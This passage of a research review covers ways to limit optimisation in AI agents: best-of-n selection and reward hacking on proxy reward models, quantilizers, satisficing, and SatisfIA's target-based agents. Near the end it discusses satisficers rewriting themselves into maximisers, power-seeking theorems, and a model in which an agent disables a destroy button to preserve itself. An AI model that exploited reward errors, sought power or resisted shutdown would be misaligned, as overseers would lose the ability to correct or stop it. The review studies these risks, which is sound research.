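Selecting the best of 8,192 answers gave worse results than no selection in only one of these eight cases, which used the smallest reward model. Many of the differences between the two methods are not statistically significant. The comparison also favours the cautious method, because Huang and colleagues chose its best setting but kept n fixed at 8,192. The results support caution when the reward model is poor, but with a better one, hard selection usually did about as well.

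Best-of-n also looks better if the goal is to win comparisons. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) proves that best-of-n with a well-chosen n achieves the best possible guarantee on win rate, up to a logarithmic factor. A policy's win rate is the chance that its answer beats one from the base model. Sriraman and Block measure the reward model's error by how often it misranks a pair of ordinary answers, so both measures depend only on the ordering of answers.

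A large n can still do harm, so they add a penalty for making answers more than M times as likely as the base model does. The best policy under this penalty draws at random from the top 1/M of the base model's answers. This policy is a quantilizer with q = 1/M, although they derive it from a different problem.

Their argument can also help choose q. If the reward model ranks 1% of ordinary pairs incorrectly, the quantilizer's true win rate is at most M percentage points below its apparent win rate, which is 1 − 1/(2M).

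| M | Apparent win rate | Guaranteed true win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 73% |
| 8 | 94% | 86% |
| 50 | 99% | 49% |

The best guarantee is at M = 7, very close to the result for M = 8. A developer who wants a high win rate can therefore choose q without knowing the sizes of the scores, but has to estimate how often the ordering is wrong.

### Finding the turning point

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues prove in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) that true quality under best-of-n changes direction at most once as n grows. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They call the fall after an initial rise "inevitable", but their theorem also allows the other three patterns.

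Suppose a client wants a report with three, four or five rounds of revision, but the reward model always scores more rounds higher. Fewer rounds leave mistakes, and more make the report too long. The chance that best-of-n satisfies the client is (31/32)ⁿ − (3/4)ⁿ, which is 22% for a single draw, peaks at 68% for nine draws and falls to 4% for a hundred. A quantilizer can overshoot too. With q = 1/4 it satisfies the client 87.5% of the time, but with q = 1/32 it never does, because it always revises at least six times.

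Khalaf and colleagues developed a program called HedgeTune to find the turning point from a sample of answers with both learned and true scores. They tested it on a language model with 1.4 billion parameters and proxies with 44 million, using 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. In some runs the gold score rose and then fell, and HedgeTune found the peak. In others the proxy's scores conflicted with the gold model's from the start, so it was best not to select at all.

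In a more artificial test, they made the proxy inaccurate only for the 5% of answers it scored highest. They compared best-of-n with a softer version that usually picks a high-scoring answer but sometimes picks a lower one. With about 50 or more draws, the softer version at its best setting earned around 10% more true reward than best-of-n. All of this requires some access to true quality, for instance from people or a more expensive reward model.

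*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) instead sets the degree of caution for each prompt according to the distribution of learned scores. By its theory, selection should be hard when scores near the maximum are rare and cautious when they are common. The authors call the second case "heavy-tailed", although their scores have an upper limit. Under the bounded scoring, high scores are extremely rare among the editors' reports, so by this theory selection should be hard.

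### How much selection the data can support

A reward model trained on more comparisons should make fewer mistakes, so an assistant should be able to select harder on it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how much harder. They repeated Gao and colleagues' design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy they found the value of n, up to 8,192, at which the gold score peaked.

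The height of the peak grew roughly as √(log M), where M is now the number of comparisons. This is very slow growth, since increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%. The formula explained between 95% and 99% of the variation in the peaks, including when the researchers made about a third of the labels disagree with the gold model. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about equally well, so those results aren't enough to determine the exact formula.

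Their theory treats true quality as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt and K is the limit on KL divergence, no policy can gain more than

σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The first limit applies because a policy that stays close to the base model can't select very hard. The second applies because the policy has no information about the quality of answers outside the comparisons. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the largest of m normally distributed values is typically about √(2 log m) standard deviations above the mean.

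Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend setting K to about log(pM). Weaker selection wastes some of the data, while stronger selection risks exploiting the proxy's errors. For a quantilizer, whose divergence is log(1/q), this means setting q to about 1/(pM). If p were 0.001, a developer with 300,000 comparisons could draw from the top 1/300 of answers. The developer would still have to estimate p. The experiments also used labels from a reward model rather than from people.

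### Repairing the score

Another strategy is to keep selecting hard but make the score safer. Developers can do this by averaging several reward models, but *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) points out that organisations typically train only one per subject area because of the expense. Reshaping the score from a single model is much cheaper.

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared several ways of reshaping the reward. They recommend a bounded score that rises quickly at first and then levels off. Their method, Preference as Reward, subtracts a baseline from each score and applies the logistic function σ to the result. When they trained Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, this method consistently outperformed the others they tried.

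If we apply this to the unbounded scoring with two rounds as the baseline, three rounds score 0.73, five score 0.95 and ten score 0.9997. The score now has a ceiling of 1, but each further round still raises it, so there is still no best option. Best-of-n and quantilizers make the same choices as before because they use only the ordering.

Reshaping does help an assistant trained with a KL penalty. If all scores lie between 0 and 1 and the penalty has strength τ, an optimally trained assistant makes no option more than e^(1/τ) times as likely as the base distribution does. With τ = 0.48 this factor is about 8, so hidden harm has the same limit as under a quantilizer with q = 1/8. A best lottery also always exists, whereas the original unbounded scoring has none when τ = 1. Fu and colleagues' recommendation can therefore solve the problem of choosing a lottery, even though the assistant still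 has no best number of rounds.

The developer has to reshape the score of each answer, not just the average score. Kwa and colleagues consider an agent that maximises a bounded function of its average score, minus a KL penalty. Under r(n) = 1.5ⁿ, this agent could reach a very high average by revising one report in a million 50 times. Once the bounded function had almost levelled off, the agent would gain more by further reducing its KL divergence than by improving its ordinary reports.

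Unlike compressing scores, capping them changes the ordering. If every report with at least 50 rounds scores 50, all these reports tie for best. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) tested a similar cap with ARGS, a method that uses a reward model to guide a language model's choice of each token. When the reward had a strong influence and no cap, the average score rose, but the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 rated the answers as wins or ties fell below 40%. A low enough cap on the reward for each token prevented this decline.

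*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies satisficing while the model generates its answer, without changing the score. It suggests that once an answer scores high enough on a quality such as harmlessness, people rarely care about a higher score. Its harmlessness scores run from −36 to 0, and it gives −12 as an example of a threshold. Developers can estimate a suitable threshold from GPT-4's preferences and adjust it using human feedback, so the threshold is only as reliable as those judgements.

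### Searching an endless series

In all these experiments, stopping short of the highest learned score can help because that score is sometimes wrong. Each pool of answers is finite and has a top-scoring member, so the experiments don't test what to do when no answer is best.

Most of the theory also assumes finitely many answers. Aouad and colleagues, for example, use this assumption to prove that a best policy exists within a given limit on divergence. Kwa and colleagues note that the scores of a model with a limited input length can't be strictly heavy-tailed, but may follow a heavy-tailed pattern over the range that matters.

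Larger samples would not close this gap, because getting further along an endless series takes many more draws. In the revision example, doubling the number of draws adds only about one round to the best report. The best of 8,192 reports averages about 14 rounds, and the best of 60,000, the largest sample Gao and colleagues used, would average about 17. Neither sample could show whether reports would get worse after 50 rounds, stop improving, or keep improving forever.

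Better data doesn't give the assistant a final stopping point either. Under Aouad and colleagues' advice, an assistant with ten times as many comparisons can make q ten times smaller. In the revision example, this adds three or four rounds to the minimum, which keeps rising however much data is added.

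## Agents that aim at a target instead of a maximum

Satisficers and quantilizers limit how far an assistant pursues a high score, but both still treat a higher score as better. SatisfIA, Jobst Heitzig's research project at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, drops that assumption. Its agents receive a target, called an aspiration, and have nothing to maximise. For example, a system that manages the climate would aim to keep warming between zero and two degrees without reducing global GDP. Similarly, a client could ask the assistant for a report with five rounds of revision.

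### Steering towards an expected total

Heitzig (2024), in *Formal framework, basic algorithm*, describes the simplest version. A task has one measure, such as a household's stock of apples, and each action changes it by some amount. The agent has to make the expected total of these changes equal the target. It starts with a model of its situation, a finite Markov decision process that never returns to an earlier state, and then does the following:

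1. Working backwards from the end, compute the lowest and highest expected totals that are achievable from each state and after each action. These are the feasible ranges.
2. Check that the target lies within the starting state's range.
3. Give each available action its own target. This is the current target if the action's range contains it, and otherwise the nearest end of that range.
4. Pick one action whose target is no higher than the current target and one whose target is no lower.
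5. Choose between them at random, with probabilities that make their targets average out to the current one.
6. Act, observe the new state, and give it a target at the same relative position in its range as the action's target had in the action's range. Repeat from step 3 until the task ends.

In Heitzig's example, an agent at home needs 2.5 apples on average. If it walks to the market, it can buy three or six. If it takes the bus, it arrives in time only two times out of three and otherwise comes home with nothing. The feasible range for the average is 3 to 6 apples if it walks, 2 to 4 if it takes the bus and 0 if it stays at home.

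Suppose the agent picks staying and walking in step 4. Their targets are 0 and 3, so it meets its overall target of 2.5 by walking with probability 5/6 and buying three apples if it walks. If it picks the bus instead, it can take the bus for certain, because 2.5 lies within the bus's range of 2 to 4. Since 2.5 is a quarter of the way from 2 to 4, the agent's new target at the market is a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, which is 3.75. The agent reaches the market two thirds of the time, and 2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5.

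Heitzig proves that if the model is correct and the target passes the check in step 2, the expected total equals the target exactly. The random choice in step 5 is designed to preserve the average. Step 6 also preserves it because if every possible next state has a target, say, a quarter of the way up its range, the average of those targets is a quarter of the way up the average range.

The agent could get the same guarantee about the average with a much cruder method, by tossing a weighted coin at the start and then either maximising or minimising the total throughout. Heitzig rejects this method because an agent asked to restore the pre-industrial climate might randomise between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. A guarantee about the average therefore isn't enough to make an agent safe.

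### Five rounds of revision

Suppose the assistant can do between 1 and 50 rounds of revision on a report and aims for five. After the first round, it can do between 0 and 49 more, and its target is 4. Handing over the report now would mean no more rounds, while continuing would mean between 1 and 49 more, a range that includes 4, so the assistant continues. Its target falls by one with each round, and it hands over the report when the target reaches 0, so every report gets exactly five rounds.

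Raising the limit to 60 would change the best option but not this result. Without any limit, step 1 fails because there is no highest total. But Heitzig notes that the ranges can come from more moderate policies than maximising and minimising. The assistant could use "stop after one round" and "stop after ten rounds", which give a range of 1 to 10, and it would again stop after five. It never goes past ten rounds, so it needs to consider only finitely many states. The algorithm needs a policy that reaches or exceeds the target, but it doesn't need a best policy.

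The developer could also set the target as a score. Under the bounded scoring, r(n) = 1 − 1/n, five rounds score 0.8, and every average score from 0 up to but not including 1 is achievable. A target of 1 would fail the check in step 2, so the developer would catch the mistake before the assistant started, whereas a satisficer with a threshold of 1 would never stop revising.

Aiming at an average can produce odd results when chance affects the outcome. Suppose there is a one in five chance that the client collects the draft after the first round. To average five rounds, the assistant does six whenever nobody interrupts it (1/5 × 1 + 4/5 × 6 = 5), so no client receives the five rounds they asked for. Heitzig's household can accept this variation because it shops every week and a surplus makes up for a shortage, but one client's extra round doesn't help another client.

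The developer can avoid this by changing the measure so that it equals 1 for a report with exactly five rounds and 0 for any other. The target is then a probability of producing a five-round report. In this example it could be as high as 0.8, and the assistant would stop after five rounds whenever it had the chance.

### Several measures at once

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) extends the method to several measures. The target is now a convex region, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. For example, an agent might have to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most €1 each.

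With several measures, the set of achievable averages can have a complicated shape, so Dima and colleagues use a simpler shape inside it. For d measures, they find d + 1 reference policies whose expected totals surround a point in the target region. With two measures, these totals form the three corners of a triangle, which replace the two ends of the range. At each step, the agent picks one action freely and one more for each corner. It then chooses among these actions at random, with probabilities that keep the expected result within the target region and make the freely chosen action as likely as possible.

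The guarantee is again exact if the model is correct and the target region overlaps the shape that the reference policies form. Preparation time grows in proportion to the number of possible transitions between states. The time for each later step grows in proportion to the number of actions and, for the simplest target regions, at most with the fourth power of the number of measures.

Dima and colleagues couldn't prove how many policies the agent has to try before it finds suitable reference policies, so they measured the number on random decision trees. Each tree had ten steps, two actions per step and two possible results per action, which gives about a million end states. They ran 1,000 trials for each number of measures, d, from one to eight. The average number of tries stayed below 2d + 1, which is 17 for eight measures. This is good evidence that the method is computationally practical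 on such trees, but they didn't test whether the resulting behaviour is safe.

The method can also handle options that nobody can rank. Suppose report A scores 9 for accuracy and 5 for clarity, report B scores 6 and 8, and the target is at least 7 for accuracy and 6 for clarity. A fair coin toss between the reports averages 7.5 and 6.5, which meets the target. But neither report meets it alone, so a client who wants one report that is both accurate and clear enough will be disappointed.

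### Who sets the target?

As with a cap or a threshold, the ordering doesn't determine the target, so the number five needs some other source.

The household in Heitzig's example eats 21 apples a week and wants five in reserve, so its target is 26 minus its current stock. With eight apples left, it asks the agent for 18, because it needs a definite number of apples. Similarly, a client might ask for five rounds of editing because they paid for five, or because they know from experience that editors stop finding errors after the fifth.

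An agent can also get its target from human behaviour. Shah et al. (2024), in *Value-Aligned Imitation via Focused Satisficing*, train an agent to exceed the level that the people demonstrating a task would find acceptable, without estimating that level explicitly. This approach depends on the demonstrators having good standards. In the quantilizer example the editors averaged two rounds, so their records would give little support to a target of five.

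SatisfIA's designers doubt that anyone can write down an objective that would be safe to maximise, so they don't assume that a higher score on their measures is better. That is reasonable when the score is an unreliable stand-in for what people want. But a target replaces the ordering with a different instruction, so it doesn't settle what an agent ought to do when the ordering has no best option. If the judges really think that every round improves the report, an agent that follows that instruction ignores part of what they think.

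### "This much" and "at least this much"

A duty to revise exactly five times combines a duty to revise at least five times with a duty to revise at most five times. The table compares the exact duty with two weaker ones.

| What the assistant does | At least five rounds per report | Exactly five rounds per report | Five rounds on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always revises five times | fulfilled | fulfilled | fulfilled |
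| Always revises a million times | fulfilled | violated | violated |
| Revises half its reports four times and half six times | violated | violated | fulfilled |
| Revises one report in 1,000 4,001 times and the others once | violated | violated | fulfilled |

The basic algorithm guarantees only the duty in the last column, which is the only one of the three that can't be checked by inspecting a single report.

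An assistant told to do "at least five" rounds of revision can go on maximising. A target of "exactly five" forbids a sixth round even when it would be harmless, so the upper limit needs its own justification. If Oshima's Adam had a duty to do exactly as much as visiting his sick friend, it would be wrong for him to cook dinner as well. An upper limit makes more sense for apples, which rot if the household buys too many, or for revision that uses a shared computer.

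The project's 2024 overview, *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs*, recommends the leeway of a target interval because hitting an exact average requires unusually precise behaviour, which could itself be dangerous. An assistant with an interval of four to six rounds could do a sixth round but not a million. Dima and colleagues point out that if the interval extends up to the highest achievable total, the agent starts out as a kind of satisficer. It may not remain one, because their algorithm can shrink the interval during the task so that its upper end falls below the maximum.

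### Would the agent turn itself into a maximiser?

An agent that doesn't maximise might still create one that does. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, considers a satisficer that accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches a threshold. If such a plan exists, the satisficer can also reach the threshold by rewriting itself as a maximiser of the same utility, because the maximiser can carry out that plan or a better one. Rewriting may also be easier than working out the plan's details. Armstrong concludes that satisficers are probably as dangerous as maximisers unless their designers find a very reliable way to forbid such rewriting.

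The argument shows only that a satisficer has no reason to avoid becoming a maximiser, which is a weaker claim than the title. But a reader's comment under the post gives an example of a satisficer who does have a reason to become one. Sally wants at least nine paperclips on average. She tosses a coin on a game show and gets eight paperclips if she loses. If she wins, she can take nine or decline them and get ten. As a satisficer she would take the nine and average only 8.5, while as a maximiser she would wait for the ten and average 9. Rewriting herself is therefore the only way to reach her threshold, unless she can commit at the start to declining the nine, in which case she would act just as a maximiser would.

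Armstrong's argument assumes that the agent can easily rewrite itself, that nobody penalises maximisers, and that a maximiser does at least as well by the satisficer's measure. The last assumption can fail when no option is best. Without a limit on revision, an assistant that always takes the better next step never hands over the report and earns nothing. A satisficer with a threshold of five rounds therefore has a good reason not to become that kind of maximiser. With a limit of 50 rounds, the maximiser stops there and the argument works again.

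A more general reply is to give the agent a target that excludes overshooting. If the assistant has to do exactly five rounds, turning into a maximiser that does 50 would miss the target. Another reader of Armstrong's post proposed a similar agent, which gets a utility of 1 if the expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11, and 0 otherwise. Armstrong answered that this agent is already a maximiser with a bounded utility. He is right, but the original worry was that the agent would make as many paperclips as possible, and this one has no reason to.

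The reply is weaker when the target is only an average. With a limit of 50 rounds, the assistant could still average five by becoming a maximiser with probability 4/49 and otherwise stopping after one round. Heitzig's basic algorithm can do something similar. If the current target lies outside an action's range, step 3 moves the target to one end of that range, and an agent that takes the action then maximises or minimises for the rest of the task.

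SatisfIA proposes that designers program the agent's decision rule directly instead of letting it emerge from training, which may make the rule easier to protect. But the agent could still build or hire a maximiser. *Aspiration-based designs: informal introduction* acknowledges that a rule against maximising would also have to forbid causing other agents to maximise, and leaves this problem outside the project's scope. An upper limit on the total helps only while the agent is still adding to that total. If a helper program kept running after the assistant had handed over its report, nothing the program did from then on would count.

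### Power-seeking without maximising

Researchers had already shown that, for most reward functions, an optimal agent tends to stay alive and keep its options open. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that this tendency doesn't depend on optimality. It requires instead that the agent be retargetable, meaning that people can redirect its choices by changing a setting such as its utility function.

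In one example from the video game Pac-Man, a ghost kills Pac-Man if he goes left, and he can reach a cherry or an apple if he goes right. Suppose death, the cherry and the apple are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, which gives six possible orders. A maximiser chooses death in the two orders where death is worth 10 and survives in the other four.

The theorem generalises this count to any two sets of outcomes, such as death and survival. Suppose that whenever a setting makes the agent favour death, n different rearrangements of the values would each make it favour survival, and that no two rearrangements ever lead to the same new setting. Then at least n times as many settings make the agent favour survival as make it favour death. In Pac-Man, n is 2, because the value of death can be swapped with that of the cherry or the apple.

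An agent that aims at a value of exactly 5 also survives in four of the six orders, and chooses death only in the two where death is worth 5. Replacing a maximum with a target therefore doesn't remove the tendency to survive. Even an agent that picks at random survives two times out of three. Turner and Tadepalli's counterexample is an agent that chooses death whatever its settings are, so nobody can retarget it.

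The theorem counts settings without weighting them by how likely a developer is to choose each one, so it doesn't predict what an agent with one particular target will do. If the assistant can finish five rounds with its ordinary editing tools, the theorem gives no reason to expect it to take over more computers. The theorem matters more for a general-purpose agent that receives thousands of different targets, because many of them may be easier to reach with more resources. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more useful training methods will also make agents easier to retarget.

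*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) adds that an agent with a more effective means to its goal might still seek power as a secondary means, just as people who drink water to stay alive also look after their health in other ways. This argument holds only if the agent gains something from a higher chance of success. It applies to an assistant that maximises its chance of delivering exactly five rounds, but not to one that only needs an 80% chance and already has it.

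### Secondary criteria that favour small effects

Many different policies can meet the same target, so designers can add criteria for choosing among them. The project's overview shows that simple criteria can fail, using the example of an agent that has a week to collit 14 apples and can pick at most six a day. If the agent tries to keep its remaining target near the middle of the feasible range, it picks six apples on each of the first two days. If it tries to keep each day's change moderate, it picks nothing for four days, then two, six and six. Adding the criteria together still makes it pick six on the first day. These criteria all fail because they evaluate only one step at a time.

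Dima and colleagues suggest criteria that look further ahead. One is the "disordering potential" of a state, which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future from there. Suppose the assistant could complete five rounds either with its own editor or by taking control of the company's computers. Taking control would probably give it a much higher disordering potential, so the criterion favours using the editor.

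Such a criterion also partly answers Turner and Tadepalli. It stays the same when the developer changes the target, so changing the target may no longer be enough to redirect the agent towards a more powerful position. But in these designs the agent must meet the target and uses the criteria only to choose how. If taking control of the computers were the only way to complete five rounds, the assistant would do it. The protection therefore also depends on the target being easy to meet by ordinary means.

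Dima and colleagues advise against strictly minimising even these criteria, since a designer may have forgotten something important. They prefer a random choice weighted towards safer actions. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that limiting optimisation is probably not worthwhile, because satisficers and quantilizers restrict an agent's planning everywhere and so would probably perform significantly worse. The same objection applies to target-based agents when a client wants the best possible result, but it is weaker when the client needs only 18 apples.

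In Heitzig's later work, the agent again has an objective that it tries to increase. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) measures people's power by how many goals they could achieve and how reliably. A person who is certain to achieve whichever of eight goals they choose has three bits of power. The agent favours actions that increase people's long-term power but doesn't always take the highest-scoring one, because the measure might be wrong.

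*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) analyses how a revised version would respond to a pause button and a destroy button. In its simple model with one person, the agent usually leaves the pause button working, unless the person is too likely to pause or destroy it or depends too heavily on its help. But for most settings it disables the destroy button, because its destruction would permanently deprive the person of that help. An agent that chooses less strictly can still act to preserve itself if its objective favours doing so.

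In the 2026 version, the probability of an action is proportional to 2^(βQ), where Q is the action's score and β determines how strongly the agent favours high scores. If we apply this rule to the unbounded scoring, r(n) = n, with β = 1 and a limit of 50 rounds, the assistant does 50 rounds half the time and 49 on average. With a limit of 60, the average rises to 59. Without a limit, the rule can't assign probabilities under either scoring, because the sum of 2^r(n) is infinite.
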